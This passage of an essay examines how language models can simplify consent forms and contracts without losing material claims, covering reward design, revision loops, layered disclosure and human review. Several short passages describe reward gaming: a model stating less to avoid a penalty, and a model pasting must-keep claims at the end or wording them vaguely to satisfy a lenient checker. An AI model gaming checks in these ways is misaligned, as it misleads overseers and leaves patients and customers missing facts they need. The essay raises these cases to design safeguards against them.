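Suppose the human version is "Liver failure affects 1 of 100 patients." A model's rewrite might keep two material facts that the human left out: "Liver failure, which can be fatal, affects 1 of 100 patients and more of those with cirrhosis." This rewrite has 17 words, 10 more than the human version, and would lose more than 99% of its reward as a result.

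### Rewarding required facts

Researchers have also used rewards for specific facts in other medical writing, mainly clinical notes. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used GRPO with an F1 score as the reward. The score combines the share of a note's facts that are correct with the share of required facts that the note covers. A model can't score well by writing very little, because it would miss required facts. But a note with 49 of 50 required facts and no errors would still score 0.99, even if the missing fact were a dangerous allergy.

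*ASCRIBE* addresses this by grading each fact's clinical significance before calculating the reward. *RadHiera* (2025), which is for radiology reports, weights findings by severity. Reporting a true finding adds its weight to the reward and missing it subtracts the same amount, so a miss leaves the reward lower by twice the weight than reporting the finding would. A false finding lowers the reward by its weight only once. Google's formula instead penalizes a false addition twice as much as a missing claim. For a consent form, *RadHiera*'s balance seems closer to what patients need, though false reassurance can be as dangerous as a missing risk.

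Penalizing only false statements can also backfire, because a model can avoid the penalty by stating less. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that models can game a simple penalty of this kind in long answers. The model's developers tied the penalty's strength to how well the answer performs its medical task.

There is less work on legal text. *LexReward* (2026) trained models to write legal answers with a reward model that scores several aspects of the text. Compared with supervised training, this raised the average of five measures of legal content by 6.04 points. A simpler reward improved the final answers, but measures of their grounding, such as the legal basis, stayed flat or fell. Training a contract simplifier with a reward for overall quality could likewise help it convey the general message while losing the conditions.

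No published study appears to have trained a model to simplify consent forms or contracts with a reward for covering the claims in the original document. The methods used for clinical notes should transfer fairly easily because the original already contains the required facts. The main difficulty is deciding which of those facts are material.

### Penalty or requirement?

With a weighted penalty, a rewrite can make up for a missing fact by being easier to read. Under Google's formula, a rewrite rated 9 for readability that omits only the risk of death scores 8.8, while a complete rewrite rated 7 scores 7. Readability can improve by at most nine points, so the missing claim would need a weight above 90 to outweigh every possible gain.

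A simpler option is to reject any rewrite that omits a claim on the must-keep list, however readable it is. Software can apply this rule when choosing among finished rewrites, or during training by giving a rejected rewrite a reward of zero.

Giving zero reward to any rewrite that omits a must-keep claim can be too strict early in training. Suppose a form has 30 such claims and the model keeps each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 4% of its rewrites will keep all 30, so in a group of eight, there is a 71% chance that none will pass. The model then learns nothing from that group, because GRPO compares rewrites within a group and all eight have the same reward. Once the model keeps each claim 99% of the time, 74% of its rewrites will pass. A developer could therefore start with a heavy penalty for each missing claim and introduce the strict rule later.

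The rule could also filter training examples. Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, had a model write up to seven versions of each text and trained it to prefer some over others, based only on their predicted difficulty. For beginners' texts, most of their setups selected the easiest version, which could be the one that had lost the most content. They checked meaning only afterwards, and report that the final model generally preserved it. Removing every version that lacks a must-keep claim before choosing the easiest would be a small change to this method.

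A model could also game the strict rule by pasting the must-keep claims unchanged at the end of the document, where few patients would read or understand them, or by wording each claim just vaguely enough to satisfy a lenient checker. The readability check should therefore cover the sentences that convey the must-keep claims, and the checker's questions should specify each risk's number and severity. Claims not on the list would still need a weighted penalty, since the rule doesn't protect them.

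No published study appears to have tested such a rule for simplification, either in training or in choosing between rewrites. The nearest evidence comes from Fox and colleagues' pipeline, which applied a similar rule to clinical notes but missed most of the notes that lacked a critical fact. With a checker that weak, even a strict rule would let many incomplete rewrites through.

### Checking and revising each rewrite

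A check-and-revise loop improves a document without any training. The software generates a draft, tests it and prompts the model to fix any problems found. As with training, the result depends on what the test measures.

*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes MediClear, which answers questions about diabetes using GPT-4o-mini and trusted medical sources. If an answer is above a sixth-grade reading level, the software identifies whether long sentences or difficult words are the main cause and prompts the model for a specific correction. It returns the best of up to three attempts. Of 30 answers, 29 met the reading-level target.

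The loop never checks whether a correction removed a fact, so the model can meet the target by deleting a condition. MediClear's prompt also contains about 30 fixed substitutions, one of which changes "glycated haemoglobin" to "blood sugar test". A glycated haemoglobin test reflects average blood sugar over two to three months, but a patient who reads "blood sugar test" could think it means the finger-prick test they do at home.

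*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes a loop that checks draft notes for missing content. Software maps the medical concepts in a therapy session's transcript, lists those missing from the draft, and tells a model to add them. This raised the share of the therapist's own content that the notes covered in every condition tested.

In the control, the same model received the same draft and instruction, but with the full transcript instead of the list. The list worked better for drafts from all three models, improving one measure of coverage by about 5% in relative terms. Between 87% and 93% of what the model added with the list was absent from the control versions. Giving a model specific missing items seems to work better than a general request to look for gaps, both for revising and for judging.

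The revised notes also contained more material that wasn't in the therapists' notes, but those notes were short, and the transcript supported most of the added claims. This loop can only add text, which is a drawback for simplification. If a rewrite says "liver problems" instead of "liver failure", that sentence needs to be corrected. Adding a second sentence about liver failure would leave the reader with two versions of the same risk.

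For a consent form or contract, the loop should start with a must-keep list that a clinician or lawyer has approved. A longer list catches more omissions but costs more and takes longer to review, so Lin and colleagues let users choose how many source sentences their omission detector checks. After each revision, including the last readability edit, the software should check every claim on the list again, since repairing one sentence can damage another. If a claim is still missing after several attempts, the software should restore the original wording of that passage and send the document to a person, instead of returning the best available version as MediClear does.

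## How should readability be traded against completeness?

Someone still has to decide what to do with the claims that aren't on a must-keep list. A long consent form may contain hundreds of claims that matter to somebody but probably won't change a particular patient's decision. The writer could keep them all in plainer words, or start with the claims readers need first and put the rest later. Some critics reject both options because they think such documents fail to inform people however well they are written.

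### Keep every claim and change only the wording

The main argument for keeping everything is that the writer doesn't know which claims a particular reader will need. A hospital editor can't tell which patients have cirrhosis, or a seller which customers will find a defect on day twenty. Keeping every claim also makes the rewrite easier to check, because a reviewer only has to confirm that each claim is still there and doesn't have to judge whether it matters.

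One objection to explaining terms is that it makes a document longer, and many people don't read long documents. *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents* (Ali, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which between 1% and 45% of patients read their surgical consent forms.

Claims are only part of what makes real forms long, so a writer can often save readers a lot of time without changing any claims. According to Emanuel and colleagues, ethics boards commonly require standard passages that average 463 words at an 11th-grade reading level. By removing repetition and shortening sentences, they produced a 14-page form that cut the estimated reading time from 31 minutes to 17.5.

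This approach can do little more for readers once the repetition is gone. An insurance policy with many limits and exclusions is still long in plain words, and the approach doesn't help a customer with only ten minutes decide what to read.

### Put first what the reader needs to decide

The second approach treats the reader's attention as limited and gives priority to claims that are relevant to the decision. Michael Yu's trial found a small benefit from putting key facts first. In *Participants Retained Information Best From Highlighted Informed Consent Form* (2019), he argues that contact details and study schedules become important only after someone has decided to enroll, and can distract from more critical information before then. Readers seem to agree about some topics, such as privacy. In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, 13.6% of those who read the longest form wanted less information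 about it, compared with 1.6% of those who read the shortest.

The usual compromise is a layered document, which gives the most important information in a short first part and then includes or links to the full text. This lets people look up the rest later, which they couldn't do if a summary replaced the original. RTI International reports that the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative has recommended a tiered consent process along these lines. The main objection is that people stop reading after the first part.

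### Do people read past the first layer?

In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested this with 749 internet users in 2008. Each person saw one privacy policy and could consult it while answering questions. Some read a company's ordinary policy, and others read a standardized report that software generated from the company's coded answers about its practices. Three of the six companies also had a layered policy, with a one-screen overview linked to the full text.

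The table gives simple averages for those three companies. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would yield 33%.

| Question | Ordinary policy | Layered policy | Standardized report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 94% | 78% | 94% |
| Is there a link for leaving the email marketing list? | 52% | 43% | 80% |
| May the company share your email address with marketers? | 55% | 57% | 65% |
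| May the company use your phone number for telemarketing? | 36% | 28% | 68% |

Readers of layered policies, which show a short text before the full policy, did worse when the answer wasn't on the first screen. On the question about the email list, only 18% and 19% of readers answered correctly with two of the layered policies, but 92% did with the third, which explained how to leave the list in its short text. McDonald and colleagues infer that few people went on to the full policy, and warn that layering "effectively hides information" unless the first page covers every topic that users care about.

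Readers of layered policies also answered faster than readers of ordinary ones and rated their policy easier to understand. The evidence on telemarketing is weaker than it looks, because the difference between formats is significant only if "the policy does not say" counts as a wrong answer.

Emanuel and colleagues make the stronger claim that people given a short summary of a consent form "routinely ignore" the full form. Their source appears to be a single experiment by Perrault and McCullock (2019), *Concise Consent Forms Appreciated—Still Not Comprehended*. The researchers gave 429 participants in an online study a 71-word consent text and let them either start immediately or learn more. All 429 started immediately. On average, they understood about half of the information in the text.

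That result comes from an anonymous questionnaire about preventing sexually transmitted diseases, and people had little reason to ask for more information. Perrault told Evans (2019), in *Is 'Informed Consent' an Oxymoron?*, that the conclusions can't be generalized to all research. Someone deciding about liver surgery has much more reason to read on. The evidence therefore doesn't support "routinely", but it would be unwise to design a form assuming that patients will read all of it.

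The first layer of a simplified document should be safe for someone who reads nothing else. A condition should be in the same layer as the statement it limits. If the first screen shows "You can cancel within 14 days and get your money back" and the rule about unused goods is behind a link, many customers will miss the rule.

### Who chooses the first layer?

The drafter usually decides how to trade readability against completeness, and often has a reason to decide badly. A seller saves money if customers don't know they can return defective goods for free, and a company running a drug trial needs volunteers. Either can obscure an inconvenient term without lying, by placing it deep in the document.

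Fixed questions reduce this freedom. The standardized reports did best on telemarketing partly because companies had to disclose whether they did it, while the other formats let them leave the subject vague. Drafters still had some influence. Two companies had identical practices on email marketing, but 79% of readers found the opt-out link in one report, where the company had added an extra link at the end, and only 51% found it in the other.

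American regulators have left the choice fairly open for research consent. The Common Rule requires consent forms to start with key information but doesn't specify which items belong there. Luke Gelinas of the ethics-review company Advarra says in Relias Media's *Researchers Focus on Readability of Informed Consent Forms* that uncertainty about this persists.

WCG's *Technology Focus* describes how one commercial ethics board uses Microsoft's Copilot to complete a template with fixed headings on the study's length, purpose, procedures, risks, benefits and alternatives. The headings guarantee a passage on risks, but someone still has to decide which risks are "most important".

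Asking readers to choose what goes in the first layer is fairer than leaving the choice to the drafter, but patients voting on which information was relevant have dropped the alternatives to treatment. It is safer to let readers add topics to the first layer but allow neither them nor the drafter to remove anything on the must-keep list. For a contract, that list should include any term that costs the customer money, sets a deadline, or gives or removes a right.

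### Does disclosure fail at any reading level?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think all of this effort is misplaced. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they argue that forcing experts to inform ordinary people "does not work" and "cannot be fixed". They say that most people dislike complicated decisions and avoid the documents that come with them, and that decades of simplification have changed little.

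*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) distinguishes overload, which is too much information in one document, from accumulation, which is too many documents. In its example of American mortgages, a federal agency designed a much better disclosure form, which did well in testing. But borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they sign for a mortgage, often more than a hundred pages in all, and every new form takes attention from the others. No single agency has the power to reduce the total.

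Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to simplification itself on the grounds that the difficulty is in the decision, not the words. In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb (2015) quotes them as saying that "simplifying fails because the complex isn't simple and can't easily be made so". A borrower can't tell from an annual percentage rate, for instance, whether to accept a penalty for early repayment in exchange for a cheaper loan. They say that nothing necessarily has to replace disclosure, although some problems need other kinds of regulation.

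Bubb accepts much of this criticism but objects to a general presumption against disclosure, and would test each disclosure separately. That seems right, since the evidence is mixed. Ben-Shahar's own experiment with Adam Chilton found that simplifying a privacy notice did almost nothing, while Emanuel and colleagues' redesigned consent form clearly improved comprehension. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could reply that people reading for a quiz aren't making a real decision, and that even those who score better may not understand enough to make a good one.

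Consent forms and contracts have to be correct and understandable even if nobody reads them at signing, because people may need them later. A contract binds a customer who never read it, and that customer may well read it after finding a defect. A consent form's instruction about blood thinners matters only once the patient has chosen surgery.

Language models also weaken the argument from accumulation, because software can process many forms without fatigue. In *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, Arbel and Becher report that models shortened consumer contracts and privacy policies by 66.9% and saved almost 15 minutes of reading without "considerably compromising" the essential information. However, a text cut by two-thirds is a summary rather than a simplification. In *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, they call mistakes inevitable, add that companies could manipulate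 such tools, and don't want to abandon existing legal protections.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that intermediaries can digest complex information for consumers, but say that intermediaries don't need disclosure laws. This argument is less convincing for a chatbot, which can only explain a risk or fee that someone has written down.

Given their point about accumulation, a hospital should still count how many documents a patient receives on the same day, and drop the unnecessary ones, before it simplifies any one form. Plain wording also can't fix a bad term, since a customer who understands a 20% cancellation charge still has to pay it. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, quotes Arbel's suggestion that some of the resources spent on simplifying contracts would do more good if spent on improving competition.

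### What may vary from reader to reader?

Chatbots could avoid part of the trade-off by giving each reader a different version. *Framework and Practical Guidance for the Ethical Use of Electronic Methods*, which covers medical research, recommends tailoring information to each person's literacy. The MRCT Center's *Informed Consent, Reimagined*, a project launched in March 2026, is exploring personalized consent for clinical trials.

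Models don't yet adjust the difficulty of text very reliably. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had five model configurations answer 98 scientific questions at five levels of difficulty, from college student to senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of them, increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step up in difficulty for only 46% of questions.

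For 33% of questions, the amount of information rose at every step of the slider from simpler to more complex answers. The researchers counted this as success because 13 of the 16 people in an earlier part of the study wanted simpler answers to contain less information. Leaving out information is reasonable for someone exploring a new subject. On a consent form, the same slider would remove mentions of risks for the people who read least well, so the difficulty of the words should change while the must-keep claims stay the same.

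Versions for different readers can vary in their examples, definitions and order. A version for a patient who takes blood thinners could open with the instruction about stopping them, and one for a nurse could leave "cirrhosis" unexplained. Every version should state the same numbers, severity, deadlines, conditions and responsibilities. It should also use the same names for serious complications, because a patient who has only read about "liver trouble" may not recognize "liver failure" when the surgeon mentions it.

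Leaving out a claim because it doesn't seem to apply to the reader is risky. Someone without a diagnosis of cirrhosis may still have it, so a clinician who knows the patient should make that decision, not a model that has read their profile. Tailoring research forms also has a practical limit, since an ethics board can't approve thousands of versions that don't exist yet. It could approve a fixed core and a set of interchangeable examples and definitions.

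### Claims that resist simplification

Some claims can't be put into everyday words without changing their meaning. The model should then keep the original wording, explain it alongside and add an example, ideally one that shows readers which question they have to answer for themselves. In an invented version of the mortgage problem, Loan A costs $50 a month less than Loan B but has a $3,000 penalty for repaying it within the first five years. A borrower who repays Loan A after four years has saved $2,400 but owes the $3,000 penalty. The model can therefore write, "Loan A is cheaper only if you keep it for at least five years." The borrower still has to guess when they might move, but can see why it matters.

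If the model can't find an accurate explanation, it should leave the passage unchanged and say so. For example, it could write, "We could not make this paragraph simpler without changing what it means. It is about who pays if you are injured. Please ask the study doctor to go through it with you."

Readers also need to know when a rewrite leaves out a claim, even one that seems minor, but not when it only removes repetition. The notice should be specific enough for them to decide whether to look further, such as "This page does not cover how long we keep your blood samples (see page 9)" rather than "Some details omitted". A chatbot should likewise point out when the text it received is incomplete, such as an insurance clause without the policy's definitions. Must-keep claims still have to stay in the rewrite, because many readers will ignore a notice.

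### How institutions review rewritten forms

Ali and colleagues' study is an early example of how to review simplified documents. In April 2023 they used GPT-4, since superseded, to simplify general surgical consent forms from 15 American academic hospitals while "preserving the same content and meaning". The median reading grade fell from 13.9 to 8.9, and the median length fell from 651 words to 483. Three physicians and a malpractice defense attorney independently compared each rewrite with its original. The physicians found the content comparable in all 15 pairs, and the attorney found the rewrites as legally sufficient as the originals.

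The reviewers' unanimous approval is surprising, because the forms were cut by about a quarter and liver surgeons marked down the Korean forms after a similar cut. General forms don't describe a particular operation, so they may have contained fewer specific risks that could be lost. But all four reviewers were co-authors, and the article describes an overall comparison, not a check of each claim. It also gives "losing ability to breathe" as a plain version of "respiratory failure", but a patient in respiratory failure may still be breathing, though too poorly to keep oxygen or carbon dioxide at a safe level. The attorney's verdict is also limited, because a rewrite can be as legally sufficient as the original even if the original was poor.

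Fatima Mirza, one of Ali's co-authors, described in 2024 how the largest health system in Rhode Island had already used AI to make its consent forms more readable. Emanuel and colleagues report that Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have also adopted elements of the 14-page form in their global templates.

Ethics boards' policies mostly make researchers responsible for what the model produces. The University of Pennsylvania's *Responsibilities of Researchers Using AI Technology* (2026) requires researchers to verify the accuracy of AI results. It also requires them to disclose AI that they use or test with participants or participants' data, but this requirement may not cover a model that only reworded the consent form.

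San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* requires the lead researcher to review any consent form created with AI, because it may lack required elements or contradict the study protocol. The university has found that such forms often name the wrong office for complaints. But one of its suggested prompts, "Can you rewrite this for a 6th grade reading level?", includes no instruction to keep the content. Another asks the model to make sure that the form covers topics such as risks and alternatives, which only checks that each topic appears. Neither prompt would reveal that a particular risk had been dropped.

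WCG's method has the same gap. Copilot links each statement in its summary to a passage in the full form, so a reviewer can quickly confirm that the statement is correct, but no link points to a risk that the summary omits. WCG acknowledges that Copilot may not find all the necessary information and leaves it to the reviewer to decide when the summary is complete.

*AI Tools In Informed Consent* (2026), from BRANY, another organization that runs ethics reviews, treats tools that draft consent language or tailor it to particular groups as riskier than tools that improve formatting or assess reading level. Simplification should probably count as drafting, since every sentence may be new. In June 2026, BRANY's *Who Is Responsible When AI Helps Write The Consent Form?* described formal guidance from agencies as limited.

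Assigning responsibility to several people can also weaken it. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, a commentator named Harter describes lead researchers assuming that the ethics board will catch errors, while the board relies on the researchers. Sign-off is more useful when it covers a specific check.

Reviewers should check restrictions first, because models are poor at finding them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhanced GPT-4.1 to Support Clinical Trial Informed Consent Review* (2026) tested a tool that reads consent forms to work out how a drug company may reuse participants' data. The tool was right about 90% of the time across 488 forms, but it detected restrictive wording in only 9.3% of the forms that contained it.

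### One procedure for both invented passages

The procedure starts with the must-keep list, before anyone rewrites a word. The MRCT Center's *Applying Health Literacy to Informed Consents for Research* similarly advises settling the legal "must haves" before deciding how to organize and explain them. A model can draft the list from the original, and a clinician or lawyer then corrects it. For the liver-surgery passage, all seven claims go on the list, counting the cardiologist's exception separately. The cancellation clause has five:

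1. The customer may cancel within 14 days of delivery.
2. The customer then gets a full refund if the goods are unused.
3. The customer may also cancel later.
4. Canceling later costs 20% of the price.
5. That charge does not apply if the goods are defective.

Drawing up the list also exposes a gap in the contract. Customers usually discover a defect by using the goods, but the full refund covers only unused goods, and the exception for defects covers only the later charge. A customer who finds a defect this way therefore has no clear right to a full refund when cancelling on day ten, yet would pay no charge when cancelling on day twenty. A lawyer has to settle this point too, taking into account any rights the customer has under consumer law regardless of the contract.

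Next, the model rewrites both passages with the list in its prompt. Suppose it produces these drafts:

> About 5 in 100 people get a bile leak, which may need a drain or another operation. About 1 in 100 people get liver failure, which is serious and more likely if you have cirrhosis. If you take blood thinners, ask your heart doctor before you stop them five days before surgery.

> You can cancel within 14 days of delivery. You get all your money back if you have not used the goods. If you cancel later, you pay 20% of the price. Contact us if the goods are defective.

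Both drafts read well and mention every topic, but when a second model or a person looks for each claim in them and quotes the closest wording, four claims fail this check.

| Claim on the list | Nearest words in the draft | Corrected wording |
|---|---|---|
| Liver failure can be fatal | "which is serious" | "which can cause death" |
| Patients must stop blood thinners five days before surgery | "ask your heart doctor before you stop them" | "Stop your blood thinners five days before surgery" |
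| A cardiologist may advise otherwise | "ask your heart doctor" | "unless your heart doctor says otherwise" |
| No charge applies if the goods are defective | "Contact us if the goods are defective" | "You do not pay this charge if the goods are defective" |

A patient who reads the blood-thinner sentence and can't reach the cardiologist might keep taking the medicine and bleed during surgery, even though the sentence looks cautious. The last sentence of the contract replaces a right with an invitation to call customer service. The model corrects these sentences, and the checker goes through both lists again.

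Then people who resemble the intended readers test the texts. With the document in front of them, they should answer at least one question about each must-keep claim, preferably about a situation, such as "Your heart doctor has told you to keep taking your blood thinner. What do you do?" or "You find a defect on day twenty. Can you cancel, and what does it cost?" They can also explain a passage back in their own words, a technique called teach-back.

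Even a small test is useful. If one reader in five misunderstands a sentence, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five testers will misunderstand it, and an 89% chance with ten testers. The testers should include people who read poorly. UCSF's *Updated Plain Language Informed Consent Form (ICF) Template + Companion Document* shows that such testing is feasible even with children. The university involved children aged 7 to 12 in revising the form that children of that age use to agree to take part in research.

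Finally, a clinician signs off the surgical text and a lawyer signs off the contract. They may notice problems that no earlier step could catch. For example, the original liver passage refers to anticoagulants, and the usual plain term, "blood thinners", passes the claim check. But many people also call aspirin a blood thinner, although it isn't an anticoagulant, and stopping it without advice could harm a patient with a heart stent. Even Rewrite B has this flaw. The clinician could name the medicines patients should stop and add what to do about aspirin.

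To avoid the problem Harter describes, one person should sign that the must-keep list is complete against the original, and a second person should sign that the final text conveys every item on it. The hospital or seller should keep the list, the final text and the name of the model together. If a clinician later updates a risk from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, whoever changes the original can see which sentence of the plain version must also change.
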